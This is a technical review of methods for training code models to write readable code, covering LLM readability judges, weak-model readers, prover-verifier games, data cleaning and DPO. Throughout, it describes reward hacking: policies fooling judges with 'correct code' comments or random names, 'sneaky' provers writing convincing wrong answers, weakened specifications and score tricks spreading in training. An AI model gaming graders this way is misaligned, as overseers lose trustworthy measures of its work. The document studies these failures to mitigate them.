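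The test scores are also lower than they should be because prompts from MBPP, one of the two problem sets, leave out the function names that its tests expect. When Fetanat supplied the names, the original model's score on that set rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

Fetanat recommends that any judge score be reported alongside the share of answers that parse. A trainer can also run the parser and the tests first, so that the judge grades readability only in code that passes both.

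### Do judges agree with people about readability?

The largest test of language models as readability judges gave discouraging results. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced CoReEval, a benchmark with over 1.4 million evaluations by 10 language models, and compared the models' scores with human ratings under varied prompts and settings. *From Metrics to Models*, a later summary of the same work, gives correlations of 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, across 656 snippets. Kadam points out that the older readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues did better on Java, at 0.31.

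Prompts based on developers' criteria changed the judges' explanations more than they improved the scores. For Java tests, the share of explanations that covered structure rose from 15% to 94%, but the scores became more variable. Evidently, a judge's explanation can cover the right criteria even when its score is of little use as a reward.

People do not agree closely about readability either. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which individual raters' scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average rating. A judge could exceed this, because the average of many raters is steadier than any one rater's scores, but a correlation of 0.02 is far below what a single person achieves.

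Judges also respond to things that should not affect the grade. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made superficial edits to correct and incorrect programs and asked six models whether each program was correct. These edits moved the verdicts of every model:

- Replacing variable names with random letters made judges accept more wrong programs. On incorrect Python code, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 55.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 80.7% to 69.0%.
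- Adding the comment "correct code" at the top had a larger effect, lowering the same two figures to 51.0% and 65.3%.
- Comments that misdescribed the task made judges reject working code. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.
- Adding a function that nothing calls made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more wrong Python programs, but made GPT-4o reject more correct ones.

Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not solve the problem. These models are now old and were grading correctness, so the size of the shifts is weak evidence of how a current judge would grade readability. The result for random names is still worrying, because those names make code harder to read and a judge that favors them could reward a policy for using them.

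When a judge compares two pieces of code, its choice can also depend on which one comes first. Kadam reports that this effect persists in CodeJudgeBench, a recent benchmark of judges. A trainer can present each pair in both orders, or have the judge grade one answer at a time, as in *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark. The DevBench judge's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of three people's scores on 450 completions, but it was grading relevance and helpfulness, which may be easier to agree on than readability.

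Grading one answer at a time does not remove a preference for length. Kadam cites a study in which judges preferred longer explanations of code while developers preferred shorter ones. Length control, which adjusts scores for the length of the answers, can reduce this bias. It can also remove a valid signal, because excess length sometimes makes code hard to read.

### Why anchored rubrics did better

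Kadam got much higher agreement in his comparison of techniques. His main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded readability and maintainability from 1 to 5 with length control. Its agreement was 0.74 with his own ratings of 440 outputs and 0.70 with the average of his and the second engineer's ratings, both above the 0.63 between the two raters. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings.

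Better models probably explain much of the difference from CoReEval, which tested models available in 2025. In Wang and Barr's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol had an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, which supports this explanation.

The anchors probably helped too, because Kadam gave his raters a written description of each grade, so they used much the same criteria as the judge. If raters each apply their own idea of readability, no prompt can make a judge match all of them. Kadam did not test the judge with and without anchors or length control, so the contribution of each is unknown.

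His sample may also have been easier to grade. It included code that four models of very different ability wrote using up to eleven techniques. A static analyzer's count of maintainability issues had a rank correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's ratings, about as strong as the judge's 0.79, so the differences in quality were clear enough for an analyzer to detect. In GRPO, the judge has the harder job of ranking several answers that one policy wrote for the same task. Those answers are usually more alike, and a judge that separates good code from bad across a varied sample may do much worse on them.

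The raters were not fully independent either. The first was Kadam, and the second worked at his company. Three more engineers from the company rated 114 of the outputs, and the judge's correlation with their ratings was somewhat lower, at 0.67.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) put more work into the rubric in *Trace2Eval*, which grades what coding agents produce for 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' requests. Experts chose 11 dimensions in three groups, weighted 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. Each dimension gets 0, 1 or 2 points. Seven can be scored from the source code alone, while the other four also require running the program or displaying it on screen.

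The researchers refined the anchors in two stages. They first revised the wording to help human annotators agree more closely, and a third annotator settled the remaining differences to produce a reference grade. When the judge's grades under this rubric did not match the reference well enough, they revised the judge's copy over several rounds to specify the evidence each grade requires and the boundaries between grades. The final judge grades everything three times.

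The judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a dimension deserved a grade above zero, compared with 92.9% for people. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because zeros are probably rare. The agents' first attempts earned between 82% and 96% of the available points for code quality. If 95% of all grades were above zero, two graders assigning grades at random in that proportion would agree 90.5% of the time. On exact grades, the judge matched or beat people on some dimensions, such as software architecture, but Shi and colleagues say its overall agreement still needs work.

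They also turned the grades into instructions for revising the work. Across 19 combinations of model and agent software, total scores rose by an average of 10.05 percentage points, and the code-quality part rose by 3.2 to 10.8 points. In a check on five of the models, repeating the original request helped less. Some gains were clearly real. In one task, an agent replaced a placeholder page with forms, and a browser check confirmed that they worked. But the instructions and the final scores came from the same rubric, so the averages mainly show that models can satisfy the rubric once they know its criteria. Depending on the combination, between 9 and 34 of the 129 tasks scored lower after revision.

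This experiment did not train any models. A policy trained on the judge's grades would drift toward whatever the judge overrates, and anchors refined on earlier code might not prevent this. People would need to grade new samples during training and revise the anchors when their grades diverged from the judge's.

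## Using a weaker model as the reader

When the reward is a judge's rating of the code, a policy can learn to write code that gets high ratings whether or not it is readable. A trainer could instead give a weaker model a task that uses the code and base the reward on whether it succeeds. If the weaker model can work out what `order_total` does and change it without breaking it, a developer may find the code easier to work with too.

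Testing a reader also avoids a weakness of human ratings, which is that people overestimate how much they understand. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed Scalabrino and colleagues' data on how well 63 students and professional developers understood Java code. Participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of cases, but answered at least half of the questions about it correctly in only 50.2%.

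### Four tasks for a weak reader

| Task | How the trainer scores it | Code that earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the code is correct | Compare the verdict with the test results | Correct code that is easy to check |
| Predict the output for an input | Run the code and compare | Code that is easy to trace step by step |
| Answer questions or explain the code | Use an answer key, or a stronger model as grader | Code whose purpose is clear from its names, comments and structure |
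| Make a requested change | Run the old tests and new tests for the change | Code that is easy to change in the ways the trainer requests |

These tasks can favor different code. A reader can predict that ten items at 2.00 with 50% tax cost 27.0 without knowing that `x[2]` marks a cancelled line, so predicting outputs may not distinguish the terse `order_total` from the spelled-out one. Asking what the third value in each order line means probably would. When the task is to change the code, the result depends on the change requested. Raising the bulk threshold favors the spelled-out version, but adding a fourth field to each order line favors the terse one.

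Each task also has a shortcut. A policy could list sample outputs in a comment. It could also add the words "correct code", which misled the judges that Moon and colleagues tested. A reader asked to change existing code might ignore it and write a new function from the request.

### The prover-verifier game

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known training method of this kind. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, applied it to grade-school mathematics, not code, using models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote step-by-step solutions to word problems with known answers, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers call a solution legible if its reader can reliably tell whether it is right.

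Training ran in rounds:

1. The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
2. They collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to the verifier's problems. In the first round these came from the starting prover, and later rounds added solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
3. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, with a Bradley–Terry loss like the one for reward models.
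4. They trained the prover with PPO, using the prompt to assign it one of two roles at random. The "helpful" prover had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover had to write incorrect ones that did.
5. They started the next round from the original models and carried over only the solutions.

Whenever the sneaky prover fools the verifier, its solutions become training examples for the next verifier, which keeps the game from rewarding mere persuasion.

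In the version that worked best, the researchers had the verifier score several solutions to the same problem, then subtracted the average from each score to get a relative score, V′. A solution with V′ of zero or less got a reward of −1, whether or not it was correct. A solution with a positive V′ got a reward of V′ if its correctness matched the prover's role and −V′ if it did not.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The average is 1, so the relative scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the first and third solutions are correct, the rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The third solution is correct but unconvincing, so it gets the same reward as the incorrect ones.

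Kirchner and colleagues also tried a correctness gate, which gave solutions that matched the prover's role the verifier's score and all others −2, but training went worse. They attribute this to the two provers drifting into different styles, which let the verifier tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without checking the reasoning. This problem comes from having a sneaky prover, so it is not a reason to avoid correctness gates in general.

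The verifier's size also affected training. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. With 1/10,000 of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were again hard to check. The researchers could not rule out poor tuning as the cause at either extreme.

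### What time-limited people could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors were slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness than on those from the starting model. According to OpenAI's summary, they made "nearly twice as many errors". With the helpful prover from the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems.

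The prover also trained for legibility still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The case for including a sneaky prover is weaker. In one variant, the prover had no roles and its whole reward was the verifier's score, which is roughly equivalent to rewarding a reader's approval directly. That variant did not significantly improve people's accuracy. But the result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

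The main result is still the best evidence that training against a small model can help people, because it measures people's performance rather than their preferences. How far it applies to code is unknown, and Kirchner and colleagues list coding as future work. Judging a short solution in 45 seconds resembles only the first of the four tasks above, and a developer must also understand what a program is for and be able to change it.

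### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. The reward penalized the translator when it rewrote a wrong solution more convincingly than average, so that it wouldn't learn to make wrong answers look right.

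The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school math |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is not entirely fair, because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have caused much of the prover's poor result. They didn't test the translations on people, and observed only that the solutions became shorter and more structured.

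In programming, the same arrangement would have one model write working code and another refactor it, with tests to check that the behavior stays the same. Tests are a weaker check than comparing two numerical answers, because a rewrite can drop an edge case that no test covers. *Decomposer*, the music-to-code system, shows how a judge's readability reward can reduce accuracy. The reward made its programs more abstract and easier to edit, but they reproduced the music less closely. Without the reward, the programs often listed the music almost note by note.

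### Which models are useful to weaker ones

Models trained mainly to get answers right do not reliably write reasoning that weaker models can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 84,396 reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. The traces came from 12 open models solving problems in mathematics, science and logic. The researchers gave two small models (1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters) longer and longer opening portions of each trace and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. They call the average success rate transfer utility.

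GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Across the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception, as it was among the most accurate and ranked first for transfer utility. The ranking depended little on which small model was used as the reader.

Reward models did not detect this difference. For individual traces, correlations between their scores and transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. One of the reward models was from the Skywork V2 family, which did fairly well on the readability pairs in *Themis*. A trainer who wants output that weaker models can use probably has to test it on a weaker model rather than rely on a general preference score. But this study also involved no code and no human readers.

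### Do models and people understand the same code?

All of this depends on an assumption that code a weak model understands is code that people understand. Rong and colleagues tested it most directly, by comparing nine models with the people in Scalabrino's study. They measured a model's understanding in four ways:

- whether it could answer the same multiple-choice questions as the people
- whether its repeated summaries of the code agreed with one another
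- whether those summaries resembled one by a stronger model
- whether a stronger model judged most of them correct

They report partial to moderate agreement with readers in general and strong agreement with professionals. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (how often people understood the code that the model counted as understood) and recall (how much of the code people understood the model also counted). The results for GPT-4o, using the comparison with a stronger model's summary, look impressive:

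| Human readers | F1 score | Share of cases they understood, implied by the F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 59.2% | 42% |
| Master's students | 65.4% | 49% |
| PhD students | 76.9% | 62% |
| Professionals | 86.4% | 76% |

However, GPT-4o's recall on this measure was 100% and its precision equaled the share of code that people understood, so it must have counted every piece of code as understood. A program that always answers "understandable" would get the same F1 scores. If people understood a share p of the cases, that score is 2p/(1 + p), so the last column can be calculated from the second. The F1 score rises with expertise because professionals understood more of the code, not because GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs more closely.

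A better measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen piece of code that people understood gets a higher score than one they did not, where 0.5 is chance. On the same comparison, the nine models scored between 0.48 and 0.58 for all readers together. For professionals alone they scored between 0.59 and 0.71, but these figures are optimistic because they use the similarity threshold that worked best for each model. There may be a real link with professionals' understanding, but it is much weaker than 86.4% suggests. Telling a model to answer as a student or a senior engineer did not reliably help.

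The choice of reader explains part of the problem. When GPT-4o answered the multiple-choice questions, it passed on nearly all the code, whether or not people understood it. StarCoder2-15B passed on only about a tenth of the code that people understood. A reader that almost always succeeds or almost always fails gives GRPO little to compare, so a trainer needs one that succeeds on some answers to a task and fails on others. The trainer would also need to replace that reader as the policy improves.

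The test also compares unrelated pieces of code, while a reward for GRPO has to rank answers to the same task.

### Names, idioms and memory

Studies that change how code looks without changing what it does come closer to that comparison. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in Python classes and had models summarize the code. With GPT-4o as the judge, the scores for GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the summaries often became line-by-line descriptions. On competition programs, where most names are already very short, the scores fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. A reader that has to explain code would therefore reward the policy for choosing informative names.

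A reader that predicts outputs might not. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared small models with 50 computer science students on short Python and JavaScript functions. The figures are the share of outputs each reader predicted correctly:

| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
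| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Least experienced students | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Meaningless names barely affected these two models but hurt beginners. If either model were the reader, a policy would get almost no extra reward for renaming `a` to `order_lines`. Misleading names hurt both models, but the most experienced students did better with them, perhaps because they ignored the names and followed the logic. The student groups are small, so their improvement could be noise.

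The same study found that models trained to reason step by step had trouble with roughly the same functions as people, while other chat and coding models showed almost no such pattern. Several of those other models got only 10% to 15% of the original functions right, so any pattern would be hard to detect. A small reasoning model still looks like the better choice of reader.

A model has also seen far more code than any developer, so it may easily handle a compact idiom that many people would have to look up. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2025) compared how unpredictable parts of Java snippets were to a model with brain activity recorded from 24 programmers. The correlation was 0.47 in snippets with constructs known to be confusing, such as `3 + V1++`, and 0.05 in the clean versions. Measuring unpredictability may thus help catch awkward expressions,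 but it gives little help in ranking code that already avoids them.

A model can also refer back to any earlier token, while a person has to remember what `r` holds or scroll up to check. Roytburg and colleagues found that longer traces tended to be more useful to weak models (correlation 0.68), but they cite research showing that length makes text more demanding for people. A policy rewarded for helping a weak model could learn to spell out every step, as in the version of `order_total` with a comment above each line.

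Traditional complexity scores give mixed evidence about how similar human and model readers are. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) links structural complexity to models' mistakes, but in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) such scores predicted models' success only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.63. A predictor trained on the models' own results reached 0.86, so measures designed for people don't capture much of what makes code hard for a model.

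### The missing experiment on code

No published study appears to have trained a code model on how well a weaker model could read its code. In the survey by Masud and colleagues, rewards for code generation are based mainly on running the code, sometimes with additions such as structural similarity to a reference solution.

The nearest equivalent uses a formal verifier, a program that checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that a policy can raise this reward by weakening the specification until it is trivially true. The method therefore fixes the specification in advance and rejects any program that alters it. A weak reader's questions and change requests also need to be fixed in advance, so that the policy can't alter them. However, the method rewards provable code, which can still be hard to read.

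An experiment on code could work like this:

1. Write several change requests for each task, with tests, and hide them from the policy. The tests should cover details that appear only in the existing code, such as the 10% discount, so that a reader cannot succeed by writing a new function from the request.
2. Choose a small reasoning model that makes some of these changes correctly and fails at others, preferably where developers also have trouble.
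3. Have the policy write eight answers to each task, and give zero to any that fail the original tests.
4. Let the reader attempt two changes to each passing answer, four times each. If S is the share of attempts that pass both the old and new tests, the reward is 0.8 + 0.2S.
5. Train otherwise identical policies with tests alone, and with tests plus a rubric judge.

If the reader succeeded in three of eight attempts on the terse version of `order_total` and six of eight on the spelled-out one, the two versions' rewards would be 0.875 and 0.95. This would take considerable compute, since every training step would involve up to 64 reader attempts per task, each followed by a test run.

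Developers would then modify code that passed its original tests, without knowing which policy wrote it. They would make kinds of changes that were not in the training, and the researchers would record how long the developers took and what they broke. The researchers would also try a reader from a different model family. If only the training reader improved, the policy would have learned that model's quirks. If both readers improved but developers did not, the code would have become easier for models to work with but not for people.

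## Fine-tuning on selected code and on preference pairs

Scoring new answers throughout training takes a lot of compute, especially with a weak reader. Fine-tuning on selected code and training on preference pairs avoid most of that computation, because the trainer scores a fixed collection of code once, before training starts. The scores can come from tests, analyzers, a judge or any other signal.

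### Keeping the best solutions

To select code for quality, a trainer can collect several solutions to each task and keep only those that pass the tests and score well. Kadam used a strict version, keeping only solutions that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings.

Fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate everything in the selected examples, including flaws that the score doesn't reflect. The terse `order_total` passes a filter like Kadam's once it has a docstring and type annotations, so the policy would also learn to write `x[2]`. The filter also skews the training data toward easy tasks, because few solutions to hard tasks pass it.

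An early quality filter, built for the small model phi-1, scored code for its educational value to a beginner, which is close to readability but not the same. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 Python samples, then trained a classifier to predict the ratings and used it to filter over 35 million samples. A model with 350 million parameters trained on the filtered code solved 17.68% of HumanEval, compared with 12.19% for one trained much longer on unfiltered code. One sample that the filter rated low only assigns starting values to a list of fields, which teaches a beginner little but isn't hard to read.

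### Rewriting the training code

A trainer can have a language model clean up unclear code instead of discarding it. In *LLM-Assisted Code Cleaning For Training Accurate Code Generators*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rename the variables in contest programs and then split the programs into small functions. They kept a rewrite only if it passed the original program's tests, and 94% of the programs in their larger dataset passed.

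CodeLlama-7B solved 18.7% of a set of introductory problems on the first try after fine-tuning on the original programs, and 22.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones. Renaming alone brought the rate to only 19.2%, so most of the gain came from splitting the programs. Jain and colleagues measured whether the trained model's programs worked, but not whether they were easier to read.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, did measure a form of quality. SonarQube found 203,180 code smells in a dataset of about 450,000 Python functions, and a language model rewrote the flagged code until 17,075 remained. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the original dataset and on the cleaned one, then counted the smells in 1,000 new functions from each:

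| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original dataset | Cleaned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

The middle column is a good control, because it shows that the cleaning, not the extra training, caused the drop. But SonarQube both guided the cleaning and counted the results. Violations of naming rules account for 46% to 81% of the difference between the last two columns, depending on the model. The only naming rule printed in the paper is for functions, and it requires at least three characters, all lowercase letters, digits or underscores, so `validate_order` passes even though that function only computes a price.

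Ten developers accepted 83.3% of smell-free snippets without changes and wanted to refactor 76.7% of those with code smells. However, they had just read a description of each smell, so they knew what to object to.

Cleaning can also break code. Xue and colleagues tested the rewrites in 50 of the repositories and found that 91.3% preserved the code's behavior. For functions with too many parameters, the figure was 72.4%. Some tests may have failed only because other code still used an old name, but other failures were real errors. One rewrite changed `atr[idx[0]]` to `atr[idx]`, and only one participant in a user study noticed. The rest of the dataset went into training without this check.

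### The DPO objective

Unlike selection, DPO also shows the policy code to avoid. Kadam's pairs consist of two solutions that both pass the tests, with the one that has fewer analyzer findings marked as better. For a preferred program a and a rejected program b, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))])

- π(a) is the probability that the policy writes program a when given the task. It is the product of the probabilities of all the program's tokens.
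- π₀(a) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO.
- ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) is therefore how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a.
- β sets how far the policy has to move from the reference model to reduce the loss. A larger β means a smaller move is enough.
- σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

This is the reward-model loss with β × ln(π/π₀) in place of the score r, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model.

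Suppose that a is the spelled-out `order_total`, b is the terse one, and β is 0.1. Both programs pass the tests. The table shows the loss at the start and after two possible courses of training:

| | Change in log-probability, spelled-out | Change in log-probability, terse | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Training raises one and lowers the other | +2 | −6 | 0.37 |
| Training lowers both | −2 | −10 | 0.37 |

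The policy has become about seven times as likely to write the spelled-out version in the second row, and about a seventh as likely in the third. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the two versions' changes in log-probability.

### Pairs that teach the wrong difference

The label on this pair marks the spelled-out version as better but doesn't give a reason. That version has informative names and named constants. It is also four lines longer, skips cancelled orders with `continue`, and unpacks each order line into exactly three values. DPO makes all of these features more probable, including the rigid unpacking, which is arguably a flaw.

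A policy trained with DPO, like a reward model, can pick up any difference between preferred and rejected code that recurs across many pairs, such as length. A trainer can test a separate reward model for such a bias before it affects the policy, but DPO doesn't use a separate reward model.

As with reward models, one remedy is to make the two programs nearly identical. A pair could be the terse version and a copy in which named constants replace 0.9 and 10. Where the code comes from matters too. Mokhova and colleagues used 442 readability pairs made up entirely of human-written programs from public collections, so the preferred program can't be identified by a language model's style. However, two separately written programs are likely to differ in more than readability.

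*Mellum* (2025) describes a JetBrains model for completing code in an editor. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still tended to write verbose, hard-to-read code. The developers sampled several of its completions for the same input, had a judge score them, and trained the model with DPO on pairs of good and bad completions. They report more compact and readable code. Because the same model wrote both completions in each pair, the policy can't reduce the loss simply by imitating a different model's style.

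Another option is to limit which tokens the loss affects. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes variants of DPO that focus on error-prone tokens or on chosen regions of the code. This should suit problems found in a specific place, such as a misleading name or an unexplained number. It would help less with the organization of a whole program.

### When plain fine-tuning beat DPO

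Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compared the two methods on six preferences: correctness, security, code smells, efficiency, complexity and conciseness. They started from 120,833 working solutions to 4,500 programming problems. For smells, they paired a solution that Pylint flagged with a randomly chosen clean one. For complexity, they paired the solutions with the highest and lowest cyclomatic complexity, and for conciseness, the longest and shortest solutions.

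Six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters were trained in three ways: fine-tuning on the preferred solutions only, DPO only, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on the three preferences closest to readability. The first three rows give the share of working solutions that met the standard for the preference. For complexity and conciseness, this meant beating a solution supplied with the problem. The last three rows give the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts worked and met the standard.

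| | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smells, working solutions | 82.1% | 94.8% | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Less complex, working solutions | 30.0% | 96.2% | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| Shorter, working solutions | 43.3% | 94.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |
| No smells, problems | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| Less complex, problems | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Shorter, problems | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |

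Measured by the share of problems, fine-tuning alone gave the best result for code smells on all six models. Adding DPO gave the best result for conciseness on four of the six. DPO alone was not best on any of the three.

Yin and colleagues explain this by whether the preferred answer can be improved on. A solution without smells is already as good as the measure allows, so copying it is enough. A shorter solution than the preferred one may exist, and DPO lets the policy find it. They group complexity with length, but their numbers support that only weakly. Adding DPO gave slightly higher rates of simple code among working solutions for three models, while fine-tuning alone solved more problems with simple code for five. DPO tends to reduce correctness somewhat, and in the correctness experiment adding it after fine-tuning lowered the share of problems solved for five models and raised it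 for none.

DPO's loss compares only the answers in a preference pair, so training can move probability to answers outside it. Suppose the policy writes the spelled-out `order_total` with probability 0.3, the terse one with 0.2 and the two-line one with 0.5, and the only pair prefers spelled-out to terse. Fine-tuning on the spelled-out version pushes its probability toward 1. DPO can bring its loss to zero with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the preferred version less likely and the two-line version, which isn't in the pair, more likely. Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected programs fell during DPO, which they attribute to probability moving to the outputs that were already most likely under the model.

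They also tried to combine the advantages of both methods by using a weighted sum of the two losses that shifts from fine-tuning toward DPO as the preferred answer becomes more probable. With Qwen 7B, this solved 19.0% of problems with short code, compared with 18.2% for fine-tuning followed by DPO, but it solved 20.0% with smell-free code, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning alone.

No person rated any of this code. The smell experiment used Pylint to select the pairs and, it appears, to check the results. The experiments on the other two preferences also used the same kind of measure for both steps. In the conciseness experiment, the two-line `order_total` would have been the preferred answer.

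### One judge for the labels and the results

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) used a judge model to label its preference pairs. It contains 10,000 programming requests, divided equally among five criteria: following instructions, explaining the code, complexity and efficiency, readability, and style. Four models, drawn at random from 14, answered each request, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The highest- and lowest-graded answers formed a pair for DPO, without any test of whether either one worked.

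The readability rubric is largely about comments. The lowest grade is for code with "little to no helpful comments/documentation", and the highest requires comprehensive comments. In a published example, GPT-3.5 called an answer's code clear but gave it 2 out of 5 because the comments were minimal. Preference pairs based on such scores would teach a policy to prefer the version of `order_total` with a comment above every line.

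The researchers trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct and had two judges grade its answers to 500 held-out requests, from 1 to 10, against reference answers by GPT-4:

| Training | Grade from GPT-3.5 | Grade from GPT-4 | HumanEval, solved on first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2% |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1% |

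Adding DPO after fine-tuning raised the grade from GPT-3.5, which had labeled the DPO training pairs, by 1.25 points, but raised the grade from GPT-4 by only 0.01. The share of problems solved fell by 8 percentage points. The fine-tuning stage used different data, with answers by GPT-4, so GPT-4's grades may be biased toward that stage. The simplest explanation is that each stage mainly trained the policy to write code that one judge grades highly.

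However, when two of the researchers graded 100 answers themselves, their readability grades agreed much more closely with GPT-3.5's than with GPT-4's. But only 20 of the answers concerned readability, and grades up to two points apart counted as agreement. All the answers came from the fully trained model, so the comparison can't show whether training improved them.

### Cost, stability and reward hacking

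Both methods take less compute than reinforcement learning, because they don't require generating and scoring new answers at every step. The *CodeUltraFeedback* training fit on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. For Yin and colleagues' smell preference, fine-tuning took 116 minutes, DPO took 555, and the two in sequence took 895. DPO also needed about a third more memory. None of these studies timed GRPO on the same task. Kadam trained Gemma 4 models all three ways but gives only one time range for all his runs, from several hours to a few days.

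Plain fine-tuning is the most predictable of the three methods because its target never changes. DPO avoids the kind of collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw when they trained against the Skywork reward model, but it is hard to know when to stop training. In the *CodeUltraFeedback* run, the model learned to rank every training pair correctly while the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, so accuracy on the pairs could not be used to choose which version to keep.

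The larger difference is how far a flaw in the score can spread. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that earns a perfect quality score, such as splitting a function at an arbitrary line. If the trainer samples eight answers per task and keeps the best, the trick can appear in at most about 8 of every 1,000 training examples, and someone could find it by reading the data before training. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples again after each update, so a trick that became slightly more common after one step is reinforced again at the next and can eventually appear in most answers. Selecting and fine-tuning in repeated rounds carries the same risk.

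A fixed set of pairs also limits DPO's feedback, but DPO can still move the policy toward programs that no one has scored, such as the two-line `order_total`. Neither method protects against a bias throughout the dataset, such as a judge's preference for comments, which the policy can learn directly from the data.

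## Combining quality rewards with correctness

A trainer who selects code for fine-tuning can discard every program that fails its tests and choose among the rest by quality. Reinforcement learning gives every answer a reward, including the wrong ones, so the trainer has to decide how to score a clean program that fails relative to a messy one that works.

### Five formulas

In the formulas below, T is the share of tests a program passes and Q is its quality score, both between 0 and 1. F is 1 if the answer puts its code in one well-formed block. The weights and the quality score, 1/(1 + W), come from Robeyns and Aitchison's analyzer reward, where W is the weighted total of findings. Consider three well-formed answers to one task:

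- an empty program, which passes no tests and triggers no findings
- a half-working program, which passes half of the tests and triggers no findings
- a correct program, which passes every test but has W = 2, so its quality score is 0.33

| Method | Formula | Empty | Half-working | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.2F + 0.3T + 0.5Q | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
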